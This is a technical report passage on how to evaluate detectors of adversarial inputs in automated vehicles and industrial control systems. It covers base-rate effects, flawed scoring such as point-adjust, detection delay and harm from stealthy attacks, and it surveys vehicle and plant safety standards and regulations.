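The two systems also differ in how soon the fallback must act and how long it must last. The car at 100 km/h has to stop within seconds, so its fallback must work without human help, but only until the car has stopped and someone can collect it. At the tank with the frozen reading, an alarm after four minutes left 16 minutes before the valve should have closed. That is enough time for an operator to check the level and take over, but the operator may then have to keep the water running for weeks.

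## Measuring whether a detector is good enough

Whether a car or plant should stop after an alarm depends on p, the probability that the alarm was caused by a real attack. Published evaluations rarely report p. Most report how many attacks the detector flagged in a test, but readers can infer little about p from this unless they also know how often the detector flags non-adversarial inputs and how common attacks are.

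### Detection rates and the area under the curve

To measure a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, a tester runs the detector on genuine inputs and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them, say 0.1%, score above it. The tester then counts the attacks that score above the same threshold. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a study of plant detectors, calculates both rates from individual readings and calls the detection rate R and the false positive rate F.

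A result such as "R = 90% at F = 0.1%" describes one threshold and one collection of attacks. It is valid only if the tester set the threshold without looking at the test data. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that developers often inspect the test data first or use the threshold with the best score, neither of which an operator can do.

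The area under the ROC curve avoids the need to choose a threshold by combining results from all thresholds, including those nobody would use. Suppose detector A scores 80% of attacks above every genuine input and the other 20% below every genuine input. Detector B scores every attack above 80% of genuine inputs but below the remaining 20%. Both have an area of 0.8. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A detects 80% of the attacks and B detects none. To detect any attacks, B would have to flag a fifth of genuine inputs, which is six frames a second from a camera that records 30 frames a second.

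### How many alarms are real

If π is the share of inputs that an attacker has falsified, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

p = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π)).

A detector that catches 99% of attacked frames and flags only 0.1% of genuine ones will still raise mostly false alarms if one frame in a million is attacked. A billion frames, about 9,300 hours of driving, would contain 1,000 attacked frames, and the detector would flag 990 of them. It would also flag about a million genuine frames, so roughly one alarm in 1,000 would be real. In the earlier example of a car in a quiet street, stopping made sense only if p was above 0.2%. Here p is about 0.1%, so the car should ignore the alarm.

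| Share of inputs attacked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 12%, about the share in SWaT | 99.3% |
| 1% | 90.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.0% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Catching every attacked frame instead of 99% of them would barely help, because it would add only ten real alarms to the million false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

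Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for computer intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate must be. The problem is easy to overlook in tests because test recordings contain far more attacks than a real plant would experience. The same detector's precision (the share of its alarms that are real) is 99.3% on SWaT but close to zero in a plant that is attacked once in ten years. The F1 score includes precision, so it also depends on how common attacks are. Sehili and Zhang (2023), in *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, therefore recommend reporting the false alarm rate separately, since an operator can use it to estimate what the alarms will cost.

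Testers also have to decide what counts as a false alarm. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), which tested detectors during a hacking event on the SWaT test bed, did not count alarms caused by a valve that opened late as false, because the detectors can't tell a sticking valve from an attack. That is reasonable if operators want to know about sticking valves. But someone still has to check each alarm, and *DAICS* (2020), which describes a plant detector that technicians can correct, warns that too many checks would overwhelm the technicians.

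### Three flagged frames in a row

To reduce the 108 false alarms an hour that a camera gives at 30 frames a second and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a designer can require three flagged frames in a row before the car reacts. If errors were independent, the expected number over the camera's 108,000 frames an hour would fall to

108,000 × 0.001³ = 0.000108 an hour,

or about one in 10,000 hours. The rule adds only two frames of delay, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre.

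But consecutive frames are not independent. If low sun confuses the detector in one frame, it will probably also confuse it in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose each wrongly flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 108 flagged frames then come in about 11 runs averaging ten frames each, and 81% of the runs last for at least three frames. The car reacts to nearly nine false alarms an hour, about 80,000 times as many as it would if the frames were independent.

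The rule can also miss real attacks. In *AD²*, blurring only about two images a second severely disrupted driving, and a detector that flagged exactly those images would never flag three in a row. Testers should therefore apply the complete alarm rule to continuous drives, include intermittent attacks, and measure false alarms per hour.

### Time to detection

Detection rates also don't measure how early the alarm comes. Suppose an attack lasts three seconds, or 90 frames. A detector that flags only the first frame has a detection rate of 1%, while one that flags only the last 60 has a rate of 67%. Yet the second detector raises its alarm a second later, and in that second a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

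Testers can report the average time from the start of an attack to the first alarm, but this average usually covers only the attacks that the detector caught. A detector that instantly catches one attack in ten and misses the rest has a perfect average, and so does one whose alarm is always on.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a stricter score that counts an attack as detected only if an alarm comes within the first k readings of the attack. The physical process should determine k. When an attacker froze the tank's level reading at 0.6 metres, the valve should have closed 20 minutes later. With one reading a minute and k set at 10, an alarm that counted as a detection would leave an operator at least ten minutes to act.

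The start and end of an attack are not always clear. In SWaT, effects can appear some time after an attack begins and continue after it ends. An alarm during the recovery then counts as false, although the plant is still behaving abnormally.

### Harm avoided

An informed attacker who always stays below the threshold has a detection rate of zero, whichever detector the plant uses. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) therefore measures how much damage such an attacker can do. For each threshold, it compares the largest deviation per minute that an undetected attack can cause with the average time between false alarms. A better detector allows less deviation for the same number of false alarms.

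At the tank, a simple threshold of 2 centimetres lets the attacker add up to 2 centimetres of error every minute. The cumulative-sum alarm allows a first jump of up to 2.4 centimetres, then up to 0.4 centimetres a minute.

Urbina and colleagues tested the idea on a six-stage water treatment test bed. A linear model of the water's acidity, combined with a cumulative sum, detected all their initial attacks. Attacks designed to stay hidden from a larger linear model still pushed the pH below 5, low enough to damage filters and pipes, in less than three minutes. With a more complex non-linear model, the same drop took more than five minutes, an advantage that the detection rate alone would not have shown.

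They also tried to overflow a tank by making its reported level rise more slowly than the true one. A cumulative-sum alarm could prevent a spill while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes, a rate they consider tolerable. That is eight or nine false alarms a day from one tank, which might be too many for a utility with few staff. The estimate is rough because it is based on about three false alarms in eight hours without attacks. The true interval could plausibly be between one and 13 hours.

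For cars, *AD²* measures harm with its driving score. It also records how far the car strays from the centre of its lane, which can reveal near misses the score omits. The system-level measure for traffic signs likewise counts what reaches the driver instead of individual frames.

All such measures depend on which harm and which attacks the tester chose. For example, a detector that prevents the tank from overflowing may still let an attacker empty it.

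### Crediting a whole attack for one alarm

Many papers on plant detectors use a scoring rule called point-adjust. If the detector flags at least one reading during an attack, the rule counts every reading in that attack as detected. The rule exists because one alarm may be enough to make an operator act. But it means that one alarm can count as hundreds of correct ones, while each false alarm still counts only once.

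Suppose the tank's recording has 5,000 readings, one a minute, and a single attack covers 500 of them. One detector flags 50 readings at random, so about five will fall within the attack and 45 outside it. Another detector flags only the second half of the attack.

| Detector | Readings correctly flagged | False alarms | F1 | F1 after point-adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 of 500 | 45 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
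| Flags second half of attack | 250 of 500 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Before the adjustment, the random detector has 10% precision and 1% recall. The adjustment raises its precision to 92% (500/545) and its recall to 100%.

Long attacks make this kind of luck almost certain. If a detector flags each reading with probability q, the chance of at least one hit in an attack of L readings is

1 − (1 − q)ᴸ.

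With q at 1%, this is 99.3% for an attack of 500 readings but only about 40% for one of 50.

### Published detectors, scored again

Kim and colleagues compared seven published detectors with random scores and an untrained neural network. They used the best published results where these existed and ran the others themselves. The table gives F1 for some of them on SWaT and WADI.

| Detector | SWaT, adjusted | SWaT, unadjusted | WADI, adjusted | WADI, unadjusted |
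|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| GDN, a network that models links between sensors | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| THOC, a recurrent network | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| USAD, a pair of autoencoders | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Untrained network | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

With point-adjust, the random scores beat all seven detectors on both test beds. Without it, the random scores do no better than flagging every reading, and both give an F1 of 0.22 on SWaT.

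The comparison with the untrained network is more troubling. Its output is always close to zero, so its reconstruction error mostly measures how large the readings are. Without the adjustment, only GDN and USAD beat it on SWaT, USAD by just 0.002, and only GDN beat it on WADI. Many of the attacks apparently push a sensor to an extreme value, which a detector can flag without having learned anything about the plant.

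Sehili and Zhang examined the individual alarms raised by Anomaly Transformer, a more recent network that scored 0.97 on SWaT with point-adjust. The network flagged 4,097 readings over five days, at almost regular intervals of about 110 seconds. Of these, 473 (11.5%) fell within an attack. Attacks make up 12% of the recording, so flagging readings at random would have done as well. An untrained version of the network achieved essentially the same adjusted score.

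#### Problems that remain without point-adjust

Even without the adjustment, F1 can still mislead on SWaT because one attack dominates the dataset. It lasts about 35,000 readings, while the median attack lasts 450. In the comparison by Sehili and Zhang, GDN had a slightly higher unadjusted F1 than PCA, a simple linear method (0.82 against 0.81). But PCA detected 15 of the 35 attacks, with four separate false alarms, while GDN detected only 11.

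They propose counting attacks instead of readings. To calculate precision, they divide the number of detected attacks by the sum of detected attacks and separate false alarms, then multiply the result by 1 − F so that a detector whose alarm never stops scores zero. On this measure, PCA scores 0.56 and GDN 0.48.

*SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (2023), which reviews 609 papers and rescores five detectors on SWaT, also shows the effect of that one long attack. One neural detector had poor recall mainly because it missed the long attack, although it caught most of the others. A detector based on logical rules scored best on many measures, but a plot of its alarms showed so many brief false ones that the researchers judged it the least usable. Accuracy is also a poor measure, since a detector that never raises an alarm is 88% accurate on SWaT.

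Of all the metrics in the 609 papers, 89.8% treated readings as separate points. At least a fifth of the papers that reported recall gave no figure for how the detector handled genuine data, so a reader can't rule out that it flagged almost everything.

#### Newer scores and lucky runs

Kim and colleagues suggest applying the adjustment only to attacks where the detector flags more than K% of the readings. Averaged over all values of K, a trained network scored 0.88 on SWaT, compared with 0.41 for random scores.

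In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested this and other replacements on 250 recordings, each with one anomaly. Lyu measured how often a detector with no skill could reach 90% of the best score among six real detectors. The affiliation score rewards alarms for being close to an anomaly, and average precision combines precision over all thresholds.

| Score | One random run | Best of 41 random runs |
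|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% of recordings | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 60% |
| Average precision | 2% | 8% |

With a single short anomaly, the ROC area of a random detector varies widely around 50%, so one of 41 runs will often look good by chance. Its average precision stays close to the share of anomalous readings, typically 0.34% in these recordings, so chance has little effect on it. Researchers who train a network several times and report only the best run also benefit from chance variation. Lyu recommends reporting a single run or stating the number of runs.

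### From recorded data to the road

A good score also means different things depending on where the tester obtained it.

| Test | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How several detectors do on identical inputs | The recording doesn't react to an alarm |
| Simulation of the whole control loop | Whether an attack ends in a collision or an overflow | The simulated sensors and physics may be too simple |
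| Hardware in the loop: real controllers, simulated surroundings | Whether the equipment keeps up and responds correctly | The physics is still a model |
| Test bed or closed track | Effects on real sensors and machines | Few conditions, and no attacks that could cause serious damage |
| Public road or working plant | False alarms in normal use | Hardly any attacks, and many hours needed |

Schotschneider and colleagues list 16 detectors for perception networks, all tested on image collections or other recorded or simulated scenes. Six were tested on handwritten digits. Testing on recordings takes little effort and makes comparisons fair, but it measures only the model's error. When Chen and colleagues altered stored driving video, OpenPilot's estimates of the distance to cars within 20 metres were off by up to 34 metres on average, depending on the attack. The software wasn't driving, so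 the result doesn't show when the car would have braked or whether a later image would have corrected the error.

Researchers can answer those questions by simulating the whole control loop, because each steering or braking command then changes the next image. In *AD²*, however, the simulator paused until the driving software responded, so a slow detector would not have increased the simulated car's stopping distance. Hardware-in-the-loop testing can expose such delays if the simulation runs in real time.

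Urbina and colleagues rate simulations as the best way to measure an attack's impact and the worst way to measure false alarms. They rate data from real systems the opposite way, and test beds as partly suitable for both. They class hardware-in-the-loop tests as simulations because a computer calculates how the physical system behaves. That is fair when measuring physical harm, but it undervalues what these tests can show about timing.

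Their own work shows why several levels are needed. They simulated attacks that rapidly switch pumps on and off, because running them on the test bed would have damaged its pumps. They also recorded traffic at a large US water utility with more than 100 controllers, where 91.5% of the signals never changed. An experimental test bed may not prepare a detector for traffic with so few changing signals.

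Showing that false alarms are rare takes a long time. If a detector raises none in T hours, and false alarms occur independently, the true rate is below 3/T an hour with 95% confidence. Having no false alarms in 8.6 hours, the length of the PhySense road test, would show only that they occur less than once every 2.9 hours. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a false alarm, which 100 cars could complete by driving ten hours a day for a month.

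### What a credible evaluation should state

- **The inputs.** Give the number of frames or readings per second and say whether the detector judges each one or a longer window. In the SWaT comparison by Ozbek and colleagues, one detector judged windows of 30 readings and the other ten judged single readings, so their scores measure slightly different things.
- **The data.** Name the version and explain how the tester divided it. Sehili and Zhang found that SWaT's two sets of labels disagree and that WADI has two versions with different shares of attacks.
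- **The threshold.** Give its value and the data used to set it, which should not include the test data.
- **False alarms.** Report the number per hour or day on continuous genuine data, the length of the recording and what counted as false. Apply any rule about consecutive frames first.
- **Detected attacks.** List each attack with the time to the first alarm and the time available to respond. Give scores without point-adjust.
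- **The share of real alarms.** Calculate p for a realistic frequency of attacks, not for the frequency in the test.
- **Informed attackers.** Say what the attacker knew, and estimate the worst harm an undetected attack could cause.
- **Simple comparisons.** Include random scores, an untrained network and an old method such as PCA.
- **All runs.** State how many times the tester trained and ran the detector, and report the spread as well as the best result.
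- **The level of testing.** Say whether the system acted on the alarms, on what hardware and with how much delay.
- **The alarms themselves.** Publish the detector's output for every input, so that others can calculate scores the tester left out.

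## Standards and regulators in the two sectors

None of the main standards or regulations for vehicles and industrial plants sets a minimum rate for detecting adversarial inputs. They mostly specify how a company should look for risks, what it should document and who should check the work. Regulations are binding, but standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them.

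Both sectors also have separate standards for safety and security. Safety standards cover equipment that breaks and functions that can't handle a situation, while security standards cover attacks. An altered road sign involves both an attack and a function that can't handle the situation, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

### Where an altered sign falls

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, offers little help when stickers make a car read a 30 km/h sign as 80, because nothing in the car has broken.

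ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a network that misreads a mud-spattered sign. Its scope excludes cybersecurity threats, so it arguably doesn't apply if someone causes the same error by sticking on a patch that looks identical to the mud in the camera image.

The security standard ISO/SAE 21434 covers attackers, but it focuses on the vehicle's own electronic systems and their data. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign never touches the car, and the camera accurately records the scene. An engineer can still list the altered sign as a threat to the sign-reading function, but must first think of it.

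The two groups also need different estimates of probability. If chance marks that cause a misreading appear on one sign in ten million, a safety engineer may reasonably accept the risk. An attacker who can calculate such a mark will put it on a sign deliberately, so its rarity offers no protection.

A manufacturer can close this gap by having its safety and security teams examine the same scenarios. ISO 26262 already requires the two disciplines to communicate, but it doesn't specify which is responsible for adversarial stickers.

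### What the vehicle standards ask for

In April 2026, a UN expert group on AI compiled a reading list that includes all five standards described here, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone can prevent the harm. These ratings combine into a level from A to D, with D the strictest. For example, a car doing 80 in a 30 zone could kill someone, and 30 zones are common. If nearly every driver would notice and brake, the hazard is level B. Without a driver, it is level D, for which the standard sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. This target doesn't cover wrong labels produced by working hardware.

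Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that trigger errors, such as low sun or a half-hidden sign. They improve the function or restrict its use, then search for unknown conditions until the remaining risk meets a criterion they have chosen and justified.

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, point out that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both assume a complete specification against which engineers can test a system. A perception network has no such specification, because it learns from examples and nobody can list every way a pedestrian may look. Aslam and colleagues instead wrote a requirement for the network's results. Within a region around the car that depends on its speed and steering, the system must consistently detect objects using at least two sources of sensor data.

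A monitor can check that requirement while the car is driving. There is still little evidence that it works, since Aslam and colleagues evaluated it only qualitatively, with a model car in a laboratory. Like other checks that compare a camera with a lidar, it can't detect attacks that target the number on a speed-limit sign.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, specifically covers AI in road vehicles. Developers following it must derive safety requirements for the model from those for the whole vehicle, manage the training and test data as carefully as the software, monitor the model after release, and set out an argument that the model is safe enough. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be issued by ISO faster than a full standard.

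Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers carry out a threat analysis in which they identify what an attacker could damage, trace how the attack could happen, and rate its impact and feasibility. One method in the standard rates feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker needs. A sticker attack rates as easy on equipment and access, but Wang and colleagues found that published patterns rarely worked on production cars. An engineer could therefore defend a low feasibility rating for one car model and a high one for another. The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

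UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without a human driver, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It contains long lists of hazards and mistakes to consider but doesn't prescribe a road test.

### A safety case for reading speed limits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The argument starts with a claim about the whole function and divides it into smaller, testable claims.

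An automated car might read speed-limit signs, also have a map of the limits, and follow whichever limit is lower. The main claim about such a car is that a misread sign doesn't create an unreasonable risk, whether the cause is dirt or an attacker.

| Smaller claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The network reads genuine signs reliably | Error rates by day, at night, in rain and in glare |
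| An altered sign can't raise the car's speed above the map's limit | Simulated and track tests of the "lower limit" rule |
| A false low limit doesn't make the car brake hard | Track tests with a false sign and a vehicle behind |
| These checks withstand an informed attacker | Attacks designed by people who didn't build the system |
| The manufacturer learns of new problems | Records of places where signs and map disagree |

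Writing the argument down exposes its weak points. At roadworks, a temporary sign may show 30 while the map still lists 80. If stickers on the sign make the network read it as 80, the reading matches the map and the car drives too fast. The second claim is still true here, but it isn't enough to support the main claim.

A calculation that assumes errors are accidental would hide this problem. Suppose the network misreads one sign in 10,000 and the map's limit is too high at one sign in 50. If the errors are independent, both occur at one sign in 500,000. An attacker with a pattern that works makes the first error certain and can choose a sign where the map is out of date. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate argument that the car is safe under attack, perhaps that it also slows for cones and workers whatever speed limit it reads from the sign.

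The "lower limit" rule creates another risk, because a false 30 sign on a motorway would make the car slow sharply. The third claim is included for this reason. A reviewer should look for such side effects, since a safety case written only to win approval may omit them.

### UN Regulations 155 and 157

Many countries outside North America require approval of a vehicle type before sale and base it on UN regulations. UNECE, a UN commission, hosts the negotiations over these regulations. Its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers cybersecurity and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024.

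The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test the protection. The vehicle must have measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks and must record data that helps investigators. The manufacturer reports to the authority at least once a year, including on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

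Regulation 155 contains a list of threats that every manufacturer must consider. It includes false positioning signals and "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which would cover a laser aimed at a lidar. It doesn't mention altered signs. The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", and after a decade of published sticker attacks it would be hard to argue that altered signs aren't relevant. But the Regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electronic components, so a reluctant manufacturer could still argue that it doesn't cover them.

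The authority tests a sample of the protections, concentrating on the risks rated high in the risk assessment. If the manufacturer rated altered signs a low risk, the authority may never test the protections against them.

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorway-type roads and the driver must be ready to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car begins to stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once. It normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and switches on its hazard lights. Regulation 157 refers manufacturers to Regulation 155 for cybersecurity, so although it defines the fallback in some detail, it doesn't define how reliably the car must recognise a falsified input that should trigger it.

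### The UN rules on automated driving systems

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for cars that perform the whole driving task (ERTICO, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also serves countries with other systems, such as the United States.

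Regulation 185 can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still lists it as a draft, which counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

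Both versions require an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible test environments and monitoring after sale. At a UN session in March, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said both versions rely more on these requirements than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. An approval authority could therefore argue that a car falls short if it reads a 30 sign with a few stickers on it as 80, because a careful driver wouldn't. The comparison is less helpful for a well-made false sign, which most people would obey too.

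#### What the UN groups have yet to settle

Guidance on interpreting the rules is due for adoption in March 2027. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions. A second phase of drafting was to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with proposals due by January 2029.

One item for that phase is end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan has proposed first identifying the problems, such as how to find the cause of a crash when nobody can see how the model reached its decision. The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers adopt an AI management system covering data, training, testing and updates. This would regulate how a company works and avoid special tests for each product. It would be easier to keep up to date than a fixed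 test but would rely more on auditors' judgement.

A UN proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* warns that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop safety-critical AI.

#### National and EU rules

Global Technical Regulation 26 doesn't bind carmakers by itself. Each country has to take it through its own legal process and explain in writing if it can't adopt the regulation, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

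The United States doesn't approve vehicle types before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can order recalls. The agency is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters that GlobalAutoRegs lists include one on safety cases but none on cybersecurity. NHTSA's separate cybersecurity guidance from 2022, also voluntary, does advise manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and false lidar signals.

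China's industry ministry is drafting mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements than the UN text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). European Union rules for approving fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime.

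### Standards for industrial plants

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. Both use four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a shutdown that a plant rarely needs fails between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. Each higher level divides this failure rate by ten.

The two-out-of-three shutdown described earlier failed 0.03% of the time, which meets level 3 if the controller and valves are ignored. With one sensor under an attacker's control, the same equipment failed about 2% of the time, which meets only level 1. The 0.03% figure assumed that sensors fail only by chance.

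IEC 61508 recommends a security analysis if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment of the safety system.

Industrial safety standards leave little room for learned models. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 classes AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" from safety integrity level 2 upwards. Under IEC 61511, a protective function in the ordinary control system can be credited with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten. A detector running in that system therefore could not replace a separate shutdown system under the standard, however well it did in tests. That restriction seems right, because a detector's results depend so much on which attacks the test includes.

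The IEC 62443 series covers industrial security. It divides a plant into zones, controls the connections between them and assigns each zone a security level according to the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 is for accidental or casual misuse, and level 4 is for skilled attackers with extensive resources. One requirement is that the control system check the form and content of its inputs. This check would reject a water tank reading of −3 metres, but would accept a false reading of 0.60 metres if that depth were plausible. Another requirement is that the system be able to set its outputs to a preset state if an attack prevents normal operation.

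#### AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is the first joint ISO and IEC document on AI in functional safety. It classifies AI by how it affects a safety function. A model that decides when to close a valve needs far more evidence than one that only helps an engineer design the valve's controller, or one kept so separate that it can't affect safety.

The document also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing safety standards. For the second, other methods can fill the gaps in those standards. No known methods are sufficient for the third. A small, transparent model may belong to the first class, but a deep network usually doesn't. The document treats resistance to malicious inputs as one of the properties to examine.

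TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information for engineers but no requirements. The committees have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would include requirements. Until plants can use it, a company that wants a learned model in a safety function has to negotiate with its assessor, case by case, what evidence is needed.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published advice on using AI in operational technology. The advice applies to AI in industrial plants generally, including detectors that use machine learning.

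The guidance tells operators to set limits at which the plant returns to non-AI systems, for instance when the model's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. Suppose a learned model at the water tank chooses when to open the inlet valve. The utility could decide that if the model's forecasts are off by more than 5 centimetres for ten minutes, the PLC goes back to its fixed rule of opening the valve at 0.5 metres and closing it at 0.8. This helps if the model has become unreliable, but not if the level reading is false, because the fixed rule uses the same reading.

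The agencies also tell operators to find out how many false positives to expect and to compare that number with the base rate of true positives, but they don't recommend a ratio. Few official documents mention that most alarms will be false where attacks are rare.

The agencies' own example is a fictional plan for an AI system that predicts generator failures. It sets a goal of 25% less downtime and a limit of 80% on network bandwidth, but it gives no number for false alarms, requiring only that they be "rare".

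On certification, the agencies warn in their guidance that AI systems "may not meet the rigorous safety standards" for critical infrastructure. They add that current AI standards are mostly written for office IT. They say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in plants. They also recommend limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved, and including adversarial inputs and poisoning in regular threat assessments.

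All of this is voluntary, as the document states.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only binding law discussed here that mentions adversarial inputs. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article also suggests backup or fail-safe plans for coping with faults.

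Developers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but Article 15 doesn't specify how accurate the system must be. The Act leaves the detail to technical standards, which European standards bodies were still working on in 2026.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to cars only indirectly. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's existing approval laws and obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Carmakers therefore don't have to comply with Article 15 itself, but a future vehicle rule could adopt its wording on adversarial inputs or a weaker version.

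The Act can apply directly to plants. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in the management of road traffic. Chemical plants and refineries aren't on that list, although product rules may cover AI in their machinery.

Plant detectors are a borderline case. The Act's introductory text gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component, but excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The same detector, vulnerable to the same evasion, could therefore be high-risk if a company sells it to warn of dangerous levels and exempt if the company sells it to catch intruders who falsify the readings.

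Article 15 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that ERTICO lists as having entered into force, postponed this to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the date for AI in products under separate safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use generally come under the article only if their design later changes significantly. Since industrial equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, some detectors may not be covered well into the 2030s.

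### Binding rules, advice and numbers

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Numbers it sets |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in countries that apply it | None for detection |
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding for approval of lane-keeping systems | Ten seconds for the driver to respond, limit on braking |
| UN Regulation 185 | Draft | None for detection |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted, but needs national law | None for detection |
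| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems | None for detection |
| ISO 26262, IEC 61508, IEC 61511 | Voluntary standards | Limits on failures |
| ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600, IEC 62443 | Voluntary standards or specifications | None for detection |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, joint guidance | Advice | None for detection |

Voluntary standards often matter more than the word "voluntary" implies, because regulators and courts may treat them as a measure of good practice and customers write them into contracts. A chemical company that ignored IEC 61511 would struggle to defend itself after an explosion.

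Even basic security is mostly voluntary for American water utilities. After the attacks of July 2026, an industry coalition asked CISA to issue a binding directive on operational technology (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*). The directive would cover an inventory of equipment, separated networks and tested backups, but would bind only federal agencies. A government audit had found that only seven of 22 agencies fully met an existing requirement to list their connected equipment, a list they would need to decide which controllers should have a detector.

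A good reason not to require a detection rate of, say, 95% is that the figure would depend on the attacks in the official test. Manufacturers would tune their detectors to those attacks, and an adaptive attacker would use others. A limit on false alarms per hour of normal operation would be easier to defend, because testers can measure false alarms without guessing what attackers will do. Regulators could also limit the harm an undetected attack may cause, for example by capping how far a tank's true level can drift from the reported level.

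Some approval authorities may already use their own minimum performance levels. Regulation 155 requires each authority to share its assessment methods, including any such levels, with the other authorities through a secure database. The published Regulation doesn't include these levels, so a car buyer can't look up what a manufacturer had to show.
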